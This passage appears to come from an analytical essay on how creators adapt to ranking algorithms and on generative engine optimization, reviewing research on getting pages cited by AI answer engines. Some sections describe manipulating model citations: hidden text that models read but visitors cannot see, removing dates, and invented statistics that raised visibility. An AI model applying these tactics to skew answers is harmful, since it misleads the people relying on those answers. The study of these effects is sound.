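Records that follow each page over time, including pages that closed, can show whether creators changed what they posted or the algorithm favored those who already suited it. They can't show why a page changed. A publisher who reads that comments now count for more and one who repeats whatever drew comments last week may leave the same record, except in their timing. The first can act on the day of the announcement, while the second has to wait for comments to come in.

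A quick reaction doesn't prove that creators understood the change, though. Creators responded to YouTube's 2012 switch to watch time within months, but in opposite ways, so at least some of them had misunderstood what the algorithm rewarded.

### Theories that creators share

Full-time YouTube creators know that a ranker affects their income, and they discuss it with each other. *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (Bishop, 2019) draws on interviews with ten British beauty and lifestyle vloggers and nine people who worked around them, such as talent agents, and on following more than 30 vloggers between 2015 and 2018. When their views fell, vloggers messaged each other to ask whether others were having a terrible week too. This works as a crude control group, because a fall across many channels suggests that the platform is the cause, rather than one channel's videos.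 Others asked their fans, as the American vlogger Rachel Levin did when she requested pictures of their subscription pages and received 41.

The vloggers had little chance of confirming their suspicions. One believed that YouTube kept a list of favoured channels. Another, Grace Victory, believed that the algorithm favoured white creators, but could not prove it with the information she had.

Creators didn't need a theory of the ranker to make some of their most useful decisions. A vlogger whom Bishop calls Melanie started with beauty videos because friends told her they would do well and successful women on the site were making them. Astrid, whose channel is mostly about books, adds an occasional room tour because such videos get five times as many views. Both women deliberately sought attention, but neither had to know which signal produced it, or whether the ranker or the audience was responsible.

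Bishop chose people who earned a living from YouTube or once had, so creators who guessed wrong early and quit are missing. Such interviews are good evidence that successful creators try to understand the algorithm, but poor evidence that understanding it made them successful.

The influencers in Cotter's *Playing the visibility game* (2019) were more methodical. Cotter read their discussions in closed Facebook groups, most of them with thousands of members, from September 2017 to January 2018. The influencers called their reading and testing "research" and ran what they called A/B tests, trying two tactics on Instagram and comparing the results. They agreed that likes and comments brought visibility but disagreed about how to get them. Some believed that Instagram could detect genuine relationships, so the best tactic was to build them, while others believed that influencers could fake relationships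 without being detected.

The second camp behaved much as expected if creators reverse engineer the algorithm. After Instagram cracked down on bots that liked and commented on posts, influencers formed "pods", private groups whose members like and comment on one another's posts. Some pods set a minimum number of words per comment so that the algorithm would count the comments as real. One member claimed to have found the threshold between "getting flagged and going viral", but only through trial and error that led to many bans on several accounts.

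Both theories survived in the same groups, although they contradict each other. Noisy feedback is a likely reason. Suppose the likes on an influencer's posts typically vary from their average by half, and a new tactic adds 10%. The influencer would need about 200 posts with the tactic and 200 without it to clearly distinguish the gain from chance, which would take more than a year of daily posting. Few people run tests that long, and the ranking algorithm may change before they finish.

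### Experts and consultants

Some people sell their theories of how the algorithm works. Bishop (2020) studied two American YouTube consultants, Matthew Patrick and Matt Gielen, in *Algorithmic experts*. They had one excellent source, a paper in which YouTube's engineers described the recommender. They also analysed data from channels they could access, but avoided tests that might hurt those channels. Patrick wanted to ask his subscribers to unsubscribe and resubscribe, to see whether fresh subscribers brought more views, but admitted he had "never had the balls" to try.

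The resulting advice mixes sound information with guesswork, since a consultant's theory has to persuade clients, which is easier than being right. Gielen published a chart suggesting that videos of 10 to 13 minutes did best. Creators had been stretching videos past ten minutes to fit more adverts, so the chart might partly reflect which channels had done that. He also recommended yellow thumbnails because of how yellow light acts on the eye.

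Search engine optimization is the clearest case of deliberate effort, since its practitioners charge for it. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarizes Malte Ziewitz's fieldwork among consultants in the United Kingdom. One example is the retailer J.C. Penney, which Google demoted in 2011 after *The New York Times* exposed many irrelevant pages linking to its site. Most of the consultants' work is less blatant. Ziewitz argues that "gaming the system" is too simple a label, because consultants constantly have to decide which changes are acceptable. *Organic Search* (Jobin and Ziewitz) describes Google's guidelines as generic and only selectively enforced.

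Ziewitz, in *Interrupting Platforms*, describes consultants as both maintaining and subverting Google Search, and says they now try to influence chatbots as well.

### Leaked documents and published code

Internal documents are better evidence of what producers know than interviews, because their writers weren't explaining themselves to outsiders. *How to Succeed in MrBeast Production*, a guide for new staff at the company behind YouTube's most-subscribed channel, became public in September 2024. It names the click-through rate, the average time people watch, and the average share of the video they watch as the three most important numbers. It also explains how to plan a video in stages so that viewers don't leave.

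This is reverse engineering in the ordinary sense, because the company knows which numbers the ranking rewards and builds its videos around them. But YouTube shows those numbers to every creator, and thousands of channels that track them have little success. The guide can't show how much of MrBeast's success came from knowing the signals and how much from money, talent or years of discarded ideas.

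A 2024 leak of internal Google documentation allowed a rare check on producers' theories about ranking. In May, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, two well-known figures in the SEO industry, publicized more than 2,500 pages describing about 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could store. These included counts of good and bad clicks, although Google staff had long played down the role of clicks in ranking. Many consultants had suspected that clicks mattered, and on this point they were more accurate than Google's public account. However, the documents gave no weights, so consultants could not tell whether a listed attribute still affected ranking. Google also warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information.

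X goes further by publishing ranking code, but a creator who reads that a reply has a weight of 5 learns only that replies are valuable. The creator still has to experiment or copy others to learn which jokes get replies. Researchers could find out how many people act on the weights by comparing posts from before and after each release, as long as they separated the release's effect from other changes to the feed.

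### Altered results for rank trackers

Consultants test their theories with rank trackers, tools that search Google automatically and record where a client's pages appear. Google made this harder in 2026. In August it confirmed that result links would pass through a Google address instead of showing their destination, and PPC Land reported the effect on trackers in *Google forces rank trackers into 500 to 1,000 requests per query*.

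Altered result pages, which also get in the way of audits, appeared the next month. *Poisoned Google SERPs*, a study by the rank-tracking vendor Nozzle, dates the first wave of failed requests to 13 September and the first altered pages to 20 September. Nothing on those pages shows that the results are wrong. A search for "white label local seo" normally listed firms that sell SEO services for agencies to rebrand. Three days later it returned a steakhouse, a directory of county health departments and USA.gov.

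Nozzle counted a page as altered when fewer than half of the search's usual sites appeared on it and those sites later came back. By that measure, the share of altered pages rose from 0.17% to 8.0%. Nozzle later included the second page of results, which raised the figure to 22.6%, with a peak of 43.5% on 30 September. The difference between 8.0% and 22.6% therefore doesn't show a rise over time. AccuRanker, another tracking company, reports that 40% of its first desktop requests on 24 October came back altered and that its own checks cut the share to 3.2% of the searches it sampled, though it has a commercial reason to show that those checks work.

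Rijo (2026) reports in *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* that Google had made no public statement by 19 October. The trade journalist Barry Schwartz thinks Google is targeting AI bots that collect search results in bulk, and Nozzle agrees that the response to these bots also affects rank trackers.

Whatever Google's purpose, the altered pages make its algorithm harder to reverse engineer. In Nozzle's first study, the tracked site was missing from the top ten on 58.6% of altered pages. Multiplying that by 8.0% gives a false drop in about one check in 21, and the rate rises to about one in seven on the worst days. A consultant who edits one page and checks it once may blame the edit for a fall that no searcher saw. Someone who edits 50 pages, leaves 50 similar ones alone and checks both groups for a week should mostly avoid this mistake, because the false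 drops affect both groups and more than three-quarters of altered pages were back to normal within three days.

Blind selection can continue, because real searchers presumably still get real results and a site owner can still repeat whatever brought visitors last month. The episode could therefore test the two accounts. If rank tracking matters a great deal, sites that depend on it should have adapted more slowly since September than sites that don't. Google's September spam update and November core update would complicate the comparison, since both also moved rankings.

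### Learning from likes

People can adapt to rewards without any theory of a ranker. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested this on more than a million posts. Their approach borrows from research on animals that press a lever for food, and press faster when food comes more often. In a simple model of this kind, someone who waits a time t before posting again bears two costs:

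cost = C/t + R × t

C is the effort of posting quickly, and R is the average rate at which likes come in, which the person forgoes by waiting. The cost is lowest when t = √(C/R), so if likes come in four times as fast, the best wait is half as long. Lindström and colleagues found that people spaced their posts broadly as reward learning predicts, and in a small experiment, changing the number of likes changed how soon people posted. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) also includes habit, which could make people slower to respond when the rewards change.

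These models concern when people post. The best evidence on what they post comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), who tracked 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets. Users whose outrage drew more likes and retweets than usual expressed more outrage afterwards. The effect was small. A doubling of feedback was followed by a 2% to 3% rise in outrage the next day. Users also matched the level of outrage in their networks, and feedback mattered less in more extreme networks, where outrage was common. Two experiments with 240 people in total supported the link between feedback and behaviour.

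Audiences strongly reward such posts. An earlier study by Brady's group found that each moral and emotional word in a tweet raised its expected retweets by about 20%, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. Such posts can therefore spread widely even if their writers learn slowly.

Blind selection would lead users to learn from feedback and copy their networks, as these users did. But a user who deliberately repeated a successful tone would produce the same records, so the records don't prove that the users were unaware of what they were doing. Most were also ordinary users with no income at stake, so the findings may not carry over to a company like MrBeast's.

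### AI images and audience demand

Some producers on Facebook deliberately seek an audience but find out what attracts one by trial and error. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, studied more than 100 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The images drew hundreds of millions of engagements, and Facebook showed some of them to people who didn't follow the pages. Some of the pages sent visitors to low-quality websites or tried to sell products that didn't exist, so their owners plainly wanted an audience. They didn't need to know why a particular image worked. Because the images cost almost nothing to make, a page can post many, keep the kinds that spread and drop the rest.

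Tutorials let creators use what others have worked out about the algorithm. According to a 2024 investigation by 404 Media, people in India and elsewhere learned from online videos and chat groups which prompts to give an image generator, and earned money from Facebook's bonus programme. The teachers came closer to reverse engineering the algorithm than their pupils, who could succeed by following instructions.

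Audience demand complicates both accounts, because videos that seem to succeed because of the algorithm may succeed because viewers want them. Munger and Phillips (2022) argue in *Right-Wing YouTube* that researchers had given too much weight to the recommender and too little to the supply of and demand for right-wing videos. YouTube made political video cheap to produce, and creators could serve viewers whom television had neglected. Viewing of the far-right channels they tracked peaked in 2017, so YouTube's 2019 changes to recommend less borderline content can't have started the decline.

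Viewing figures don't measure demand directly, however, because the recommender helped decide what people saw. A better test would compare audiences who reached the same videos through recommendations, searches and links from other sites. If demand mostly determines which creators succeed, those who think they have worked out the algorithm may instead have learned what their audience likes. YouTube's advice to creators, to focus on the audience's tastes instead of the algorithm, would then be largely correct, although it also serves YouTube's interests.

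### What secrecy and penalties can stop

Most successful producers probably know the main signals and find out by trial and imitation which content scores well on them. How much they rely on knowledge rather than trial and imitation matters because platforms' usual defences work mainly against producers who understand the algorithm and set out to exploit it. Keeping a formula secret, or feeding false data to the tools that probe it, slows producers who are trying to work it out, but a publisher who copies last week's most successful content doesn't need the formula.

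Penalties based on intent have a similar gap. Google's policy on mass-produced pages covers those made mainly to manipulate rankings. A site owner who keeps adding pages because earlier ones drew visitors can give searchers the same poor results without leaving clear evidence of manipulation. The Ziewitz fieldwork suggests that intent is hard to judge even among professionals.

Changing what an algorithm rewards affects both producers who work out the algorithm and those it selects. In 2011 and 2012, when YouTube's algorithm rewarded clicks, a group of YouTubers known as the Reply Girls drew millions of views with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Bishop recounts that YouTube's move to watch time ended that business. It would have done so whether or not the women understood the algorithm. After such a change, producers begin searching for whatever the new signal rewards.

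Secrecy also harms creators who don't want to game the algorithm, and it harms the smallest ones most. Cotter's *Platform Epistemology* describes how influencers learn about the algorithm partly from contacts at the platform and from paid experts. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit for online creators, sent members a log of suspected platform changes, but membership cost $75 to $500 a year. Lucy, a vlogger who was a student when the guild began, told Bishop that she could not afford to join and knew nothing about algorithm changes when they happened.

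## How being used in an AI answer differs from ranking in a list

The owner of a page in a list of search results can look up the page's position and count the visitors the list sends. An AI answer engine, which finds web pages and writes one answer from them, gives the owner much less information about position and far fewer visitors. Consultants use the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for the work of getting content retrieved, cited or recommended by these engines. How far GEO differs from search engine optimization (SEO) depends on how the engine produces its answer.

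### From question to cited answer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT which electric kettle is quietest, and a small review site has tested a dozen of them.

An AI system first has to decide whether to search. In OpenAI's developer documentation, the model makes that choice. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes the same arrangement for Claude, which searches for things that change, such as prices and news, and otherwise answers from its training. Shopping questions therefore trigger far more searches than general knowledge questions. Tannenbaum (2026), whose company measures brands' visibility in AI answers, found in *From Prompt to Recommendation* that ChatGPT searched for 18 of 23 commercial questions but only 2 of 55 informational ones.

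Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results, show nearly the opposite pattern. Google has already run the search, so it only has to decide whether a summary would add anything. In a December 2025 test cited in *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), Overviews appeared for 17.4% of shopping queries and 94.6% of requests for a simple explanation.

If the engine searches, it usually writes its own queries. In an example from Google's guide for site owners, a question about a weedy lawn becomes "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The engine then uses each query to pick candidate pages for its model to read, a step called retrieval.

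Next, the engine reorders the candidates. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a working replica of such an engine with 171,003 web documents. BM25 selects candidate passages by the words they share with the question, and a slower model then scores each passage against the question. Only the highest-scoring passages go into the context, the text given to the model that writes the answer.

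That text can be very short. The SEO consultancy RESONEO recorded about 1,250 ChatGPT answers in July 2026 and reports in *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) that the model usually received only a title, an address and about 200 characters from each page. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack* reports that ChatGPT opened no pages in 93% of answers in its fast mode. If the kettle site gives its noise measurements in the fifth paragraph, the model may never receive them.

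Finally, the model writes the answer, often citing fewer pages than it used. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) examines about 14,000 conversations and finds that Perplexity's Sonar model visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four.

### Three chances to be left out

A page can drop out when the engine doesn't search, doesn't retrieve it or doesn't cite it. The chance of a citation is therefore a product:

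Pr(cited) = Pr(search) × Pr(retrieved given search) × Pr(cited given retrieved)

Suppose the engine searches 42% of the time, retrieves the kettle page in 5% of those searches, and cites it in 30% of the cases where it retrieves it:

0.42 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0063

The page appears in about one answer in 160. The first figure comes from *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026), which found citations in 42.2% of ChatGPT's answers to a set of Swiss consumer questions. That share is a rough stand-in for how often ChatGPT searched. The other two figures are invented.

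Now suppose the owner rewrites the page so that the engine is 40% more likely to cite it after retrieving it, but the new wording matches fewer searches and cuts retrieval by 30%:

0.42 × 0.035 × 0.42 = 0.0062

A cut in retrieval of more than 28.6% cancels a 40% gain in the last factor. Kim and colleagues found that rewriting body text could push pages out of retrieval. An experiment that gives a model a fixed set of pages can't detect this loss. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) argues more generally that even perfect knowledge of the last factor is not enough to predict how often an engine will cite a page.

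The first factor, how often the assistant searches, can change without any action by producers. According to Semrush figures in MediaPost, the share of ChatGPT sessions that used search ranged from 15% to 66.3% over one study period, so a site's citations could have quadrupled even if its pages stayed the same.

Estimates of the last factor, the share of retrieved pages that get cited, differ even more for ChatGPT. *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another* (Linehan, 2026) puts it at about 50%, AirOps at 15%, and a consultant's study cited in *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) at 3.1%. The estimates probably differ partly because "retrieved" can mean anything from appearing in a list of results to being opened and read. RESONEO found that ChatGPT cited 74% of the pages it opened and 7% of those it only listed. Either definition works if both factors use it. Listing a page 5% of the time and citing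 30% of listed pages gives the same result as opening it 2% of the time and citing 75% of opened pages. But multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by a citation rate from another can give a meaningless result if the studies define retrieval differently.

### A share of a text that keeps changing

A list gives each page one position, but an answer can cite a page for a minor point, base half its text on that page, or use the page's facts without credit. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) distinguishes being listed as a source from contributing to the text. Martinez's survey of 45 studies, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), distinguishes seven meanings of visibility, one of which is whether the answer reports the page accurately.

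This makes adaptation different, but not necessarily harder. Suppose the answer recommends a kettle because of the kettle site's tests but cites a magazine that repeated them, so the site earns nothing. The site will probably start pursuing citations, because they are easy to count, even when doing so doesn't improve the information.

Answers also vary between runs. When Schulte and colleagues repeated a question within a day, they found largely different sources. This variation makes reverse engineering harder. If an engine cites a page in 10% of its answers, ten tries will produce no citation about a third of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 14% after a rewrite, the page's owner would need roughly 1,000 answers from before it and 1,000 from after.

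A company can afford that, since Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches. At that rate, 2,000 answers with one search each would cost $20 plus the charge for processing the text. But answers bought this way may not match what the public sees. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI's developer service and ChatGPT named rather different brands for the same questions.

### A model as the reader

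Curiosity-gap headlines should work badly on a model that sees only a title and 200 characters, because that text leaves out the fact the headline withholds. A title that names the quietest kettle gives the model something to use, while "You won't believe which kettle won" does not. If so, answer engines should push publishers toward titles that state the main fact, whereas clicks at Upworthy often rewarded withholding it. Such titles also give people less reason to visit the publisher's site.

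Other kinds of gaming should get easier. People can leave a repetitive page, and the ranker may count that against it. Repetition doesn't drive a model away, and a model can also read text that people cannot see. According to Search Engine Land, the copies of web pages that OpenAI stores include text that a site's styling code hides from visitors. A seller could therefore add claims to a page that customers would never see or complain about, though this doesn't establish that hidden text changes the answers.

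### Fewer clicks to learn from

Clicks reward producers and also provide training data for the ranking system. Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of data about searchers' behaviour, according to the US antitrust ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. The data Google collects include which link a person clicked and how quickly they came back.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *NExT-Search* why answers weaken this loop. Someone who dislikes an answer can press a thumbs-down button, but that doesn't show whether the fault lay in the queries, the retrieved pages or the writing. Shoppers who clicked on a misleading kettle review in a list would go straight back to the results, and the ranker could learn from that. If an answer repeats the review, few people visit the page, so the ranker has little behaviour to learn from. Bad pages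 could therefore keep their place for longer.

Producers also lose information when fewer people click through to their sites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied a month of browsing by 900 US adults in 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview about 1% of the time. Questions that trigger Overviews might need fewer clicks anyway, but a randomized experiment suggests that the Overviews themselves reduce clicks. The researchers, writing in ProMarket, recruited more than 1,000 people and removed Overviews for some of them. When an Overview appeared, it cut clicks to outside sites by 39.8%.

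AI answers that use a page without sending anyone to it should slow blind selection most, because a publisher who repeats whatever brought visitors last month learns nothing from them. Producers who study the engines have other data. In June 2026, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* announced figures on how often a site's pages appear in AI features, and Rijo describes a Bing report that also lists the queries used to retrieve pages. Google's report still had no click or query data when it reached most site owners, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*. Site owners may come to optimize for appearances in AI features because Google gives them that number.

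### Other people's pages and the model's memory

A kettle maker can try to push its own page up a ranked list. An AI answer that recommends a kettle may draw on a magazine, a forum and a shop, none of which the maker controls. This makes it harder for the maker to adapt and moves the work to other people's sites, where it can seek reviews and coverage. Paying for mentions on those sites is the obvious equivalent of buying links to raise a page's ranking.

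A model can also recommend a brand from its training data without retrieving or citing anything. Tannenbaum adds a separate term for this, since the product of three probabilities covers only citations that follow a search. Training may also influence what the model searches for. In 21 of 27 ChatGPT conversations that Rijo describes, ChatGPT's first search query named a brand the user hadn't typed. Brands named in the queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the search results. The sample is small, and a brand's fame might explain both why it was searched for and why it was recommended.

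However, an AI model can recognize a product but rarely recommend it. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products by name but suggested them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions about what to buy or use.

Changing what a model has learned in training is the slowest way to adapt. cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study* points out that this knowledge changes only with a new release. If a kettle maker got a hundred sites to mention its product this month, it would have to wait until then for any change, and by that time nobody could tell which mentions had mattered. New companies are at the greatest disadvantage, much as newer products were in Amazon's early rankings.

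### How much is really new

Google's guide makes the best case that GEO is simply SEO. Its AI features use the same index and core ranking systems as ordinary search, so a page must be findable in search to appear in an AI answer. Google tells site owners they don't need special files or a special writing style. Kim and colleagues note that Microsoft's Copilot similarly relies on Bing. In July, RESONEO found that about three-quarters of the search results in ChatGPT's paid "thinking" mode came from Google.

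The three probabilities support this argument. Better wording might raise the last one by tens of percent, but moving a page from fortieth place to fifth could increase the middle one many times over. Martinez finds that relevance to the question and position in the context are the influences most consistently confirmed by studies.

The other differences also partly predate AI answers. Google has shown extracts and summaries on its results pages for more than a decade. As many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website, according to SparkToro figures in UCLA Anderson Review. Rankings in a list vary too, and Google now shows false rankings to software it suspects of tracking them.

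The argument is convincing for Google's own AI features, although Google also has an interest in discouraging attempts to influence them. It is weaker for ChatGPT because, in July, the fast mode that free users got drew almost entirely on OpenAI's own index, except for questions about live events. Only 1.5% of the pages it returned from that index appeared in Bing's top 20 for the same queries. The system also changes quickly. Search Engine Land reports that paid thinking mode fell from 3.56 searches per conversation in July to 1.90 in August, so a tactic based on the July system could have been out of date within weeks.

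Being used in an AI answer brings a different reward from ranking in a list, even when the methods are the same. A publisher that depends on advertising needs the visit, so an answer that uses its kettle tests may remove the income that paid for them. The kettle maker needs only the recommendation, because a shopper can buy the kettle anywhere. Sellers will therefore probably keep most of their incentive to adapt to answer engines, while independent reviewers lose some of their incentive to publish.

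## Controlled tests of optimizing for AI answers and shopping agents

The best-known claim about generative engine optimization, that it can raise a page's visibility by up to 40%, comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the practice. The experiment measured only what a model did with pages the researchers had already given it. Martinez points out that commercial accounts often turn the figure into a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

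### Where the 40% comes from

For each of 1,000 test questions, Aggarwal and colleagues gave the text of the top five Google results to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, and generated the answer again. Their main score was the share of the answer's words credited to the page, with words near the start counting for more. The five pages' shares add up to 100%.

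| How the page was changed | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 19.3% |
| Quotations added | 27.2% |
| Statistics added | 25.2% |
| Smoother prose | 24.7% |
| Sources cited | 24.6% |
| Technical terms added | 22.7% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Unusual words added | 20.5% |
| Search words repeated | 17.7% |

A rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a relative gain of 41%, but this doesn't mean that 41% more people saw or clicked on the page.

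The experiment also did not strictly require the rewriter to be truthful. In one published example, the rewriter added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to an article about robots and jobs, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%.

A smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, gave similar results. Quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%. According to Martinez, the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them.

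Aggarwal and colleagues also tried rewriting all five pages at once. When every page added citations to sources, the share of the answer drawn from the page Google had ranked fifth rose 115.1% on average, while the first-ranked page's share fell 30.3%. They saw this as a chance for small sites to compete with large ones. The percentages differ so much mainly because the pages started with different shares. If the top page began with 35% of the answer and the fifth with 9%, the loss and the gain would both be about 10 percentage points. Google also already ranks a fifth-place page above nearly every other page on the web for that question, so we can learn little from this result about sites ranked fiftieth.

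### The same rewrites on other material

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested most of these rewrites on shop products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. They measured how many places a page moved up in the order of citations. They also tested two new methods, one that combines seven of the rewrites and one that puts a summary written for language models at the top of the page.

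With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain. All three involved shop products or video games and came from two of the researchers' own methods. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, no method produced a significant gain, and all of them moved shop products down on average.

The three gains survived a correction for running many tests, so they are probably real, but they are small. The largest was 0.36 of a place, for shop products with a summary at the top. That method left 61% of products where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. Moving an unedited product to the top of the list the model read raised it 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much.

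These results differ from the earlier ones partly because the studies used different measures. A model can use many words from a page and still cite it late. Puerto and colleagues go further and argue that the original results agree with theirs, because the scores fall once position counts, but the drop is small. With quotations added, the page's share fell from 27.8% to 27.2%, still far above 19.3%. Different models and material probably account for some of the gap. Adding statistics, one of the best methods in the original test, moved pages down 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates.

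### Details that decide between two pages

Rewriting a whole page changes many things at once, but *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested 18 differences separately. The researchers, who work at the software company Sprinklr, gave six models pairs of product reviews that differed in only one way and recorded which review each model cited first. They replaced the brand names with invented ones and showed each pair in both orders, except when testing the effect of position. The experiment included 252,000 trials.

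The table gives the odds that a model cited the expected winner first, for the least and most sensitive of the six models. Odds of 1 mean the difference did not matter. Odds of 6.26 mean that in a typical pair the model cited the expected winner first about 86% of the time (6.26 / 7.26).

| Difference between the two reviews | Lowest odds | Highest odds |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, or about another product | 221 | Over 10,000 |
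| Listed first, or listed second | 1,795 | Over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026, or dated 2019 | 14.4 | Over 10,000 |
| Gives the price, or leaves it out | 6.26 | Over 10,000 |
| Confident wording, or hedged wording | 2.67 | 754 |
| Claims with evidence, or without it | 2.09 | Over 10,000 |
| Clear sections, or dense paragraphs | 0.78 | 1.68 |

Vishwakarma and colleagues call the top four rows gatekeepers and say their odds are above 100 in every model, but their figures for price are below 100 in four of the six models. The order of importance is still clear. Formatting, which GEO guides often recommend, hardly mattered.

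The very large effect of position came from a test in which the two reviews had the same content, so the model had no other reason to choose between them. Position decides between equal reviews, but this test can't show whether it would outweigh a real difference in quality. All the material was about products, so the advantage of giving a price may not apply to questions about history or medicine.

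Dates are the easiest of these signals to game. GPT-5.2 almost always cited a review dated 2026 ahead of one dated 2019. But the odds that it cited the 2026 review ahead of an undated one were about 2 to 1, and the odds that it cited the undated review ahead of the 2019 one were 1.5 to 1. The model seems to penalize an old date heavily only when it can compare it with a newer one. The owner of a site with an old article could remove the date and, against a 2026 review, go from almost never being cited first to being cited first about a third of the time. Readers then couldn't tell that the article was old. The paper's checklist lists updating timestamps among the quick wins, but this helps readers only if the site owner also updates the article.

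The preference for confident wording creates a similar problem. The hedged reviews in the test were clumsy, with phrases such as "might possibly deliver", so the models may have been responding to the quality of the writing rather than its confidence. But if models also favor confident wording over well-written hedges, a reviewer who admits that a battery test was inconclusive will lose citations to one who doesn't.

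### Software that learns what a model prefers

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoGEO, a system that works out its own rules for rewriting pages instead of using hand-picked ones. For each of thousands of questions, it finds the pages that the AI answer used most and least. A language model explains the difference, and further steps merge the explanations into a short list of rules. A large model can then rewrite any page to follow them.

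Wu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to do the rewriting at under 1% of the cost. It writes several versions of a page, and each version earns a reward with three equally weighted parts:

reward = visibility in the answer + share of the rules followed + agreement with the original page

The third part of the reward favors versions that keep the original's main points and don't contradict them. It is meant to let the page gain visibility without making the answer worse. Across three sets of questions, the system raised visibility by an average of 36%, while measures of the answers' relevance, faithfulness and clarity held up.

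An invented fact would pass the agreement check if it contradicted nothing in the original. A rule about accuracy might catch it, but only if the system had learned such a rule from the answering model's behaviour. Automated judges may also miss a false detail in a fluent answer.

Site owners rarely know which questions people will ask. To work around this, Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos (2026), in *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization*, use software that lists the things a page mentions and looks them up in a database of linked facts. It then finds related facts that several parts of the page point to but the page leaves out, and adds the most relevant in short clauses. Visibility rose by up to 15.9% on the word-based measures and up to 17.6% on the measures that rely on an AI judge, and pages gained citations nearly twice as often as they lost them. *Think Before Writing* (2026) addresses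 the same uncertainty by having a model generate many questions on one topic and looking for pages that the answers cite repeatedly.

Filling gaps could help readers more than changing the tone, because it adds information. But if competing sites all filled their gaps from the same database, their pages would become more alike.

### Putting the search stage back

All the tests described so far give the model the pages directly, so they can't show whether rewriting a page makes it less likely to be retrieved. Kim and colleagues measured retrieval, reordering and citation separately in their replica of an answer engine. For each question, they rewrote one of the ten pages that had reached the answering model, returned it to the collection and ran the question again. The "body rewritten" row averages the results of ten rewriting methods, including AutoGEO.

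| Version of the page | In the top 20 after retrieval | In the top 10 after reordering | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body rewritten | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Body rewritten by AutoGEO's rules | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Only title, headings and other labels rewritten | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Body and labels rewritten | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Kim and colleagues' own method | 75% | 80% | 58% |

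Rewriting the body lowered the page's chances at every stage. Technical and rare words especially hurt retrieval, since a page that says "alimentary routines" no longer matches a search for "eating". AutoGEO did the most damage, because it made pages much longer and diluted the words people search for. Rewriting the title, headings and labels improved retrieval, because those fields then contained more names and numbers that people search for.

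The middle column overstates the harm. Kim and colleagues picked only pages that were already in the top ten, so the starting figure is 100% and edits can only lower it. Even light grammar edits lowered it by 9%. Their own method, which treats the labels and the body differently, had the best citation rate, but they designed it after studying results from the same replica, so it may do less well elsewhere.

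The table also helps explain why AutoGEO looks good in one test and bad in another. The model can cite only pages in its top ten, so dividing the last column by the middle one gives the citation rate among pages the model read. That rate is 50% for the originals and 67% for AutoGEO's versions (39 / 58). AutoGEO's pages did well once they reached the model, as in the tests that supplied pages to the model directly, but too few of them made the top ten. Some of the rise may be a selection effect, since the pages that stayed in the top ten despite the rewrite were probably the strongest to begin with.

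How much a rewrite hurts retrieval also depends on the search method. When Kim and colleagues replaced BM25 with a retriever that compares meanings instead of words, AutoGEO's loss in the top 20 shrank from 36% to 2%. Site owners can't see which method a commercial engine uses.

A test with a fixed set of pages can show that wording changes what a model does with a page it is given, and it isolates that effect better than any observation of a live engine. However, it can overestimate or underestimate total citations. It shows a gain for AutoGEO that a full engine may cancel, and it misses most of the benefit of a better title. It also usually gives the model the whole page, while some commercial modes pass on only a short extract.

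The instructions given to the model can also affect the results. Several of the product tests ask a model for a complete ranking, which few shoppers do. *CITECHOICE* (2026) instead gives a model saved pages and ordinary instructions to answer the user's question, without telling it that anyone is comparing documents.

### Rewriting product listings

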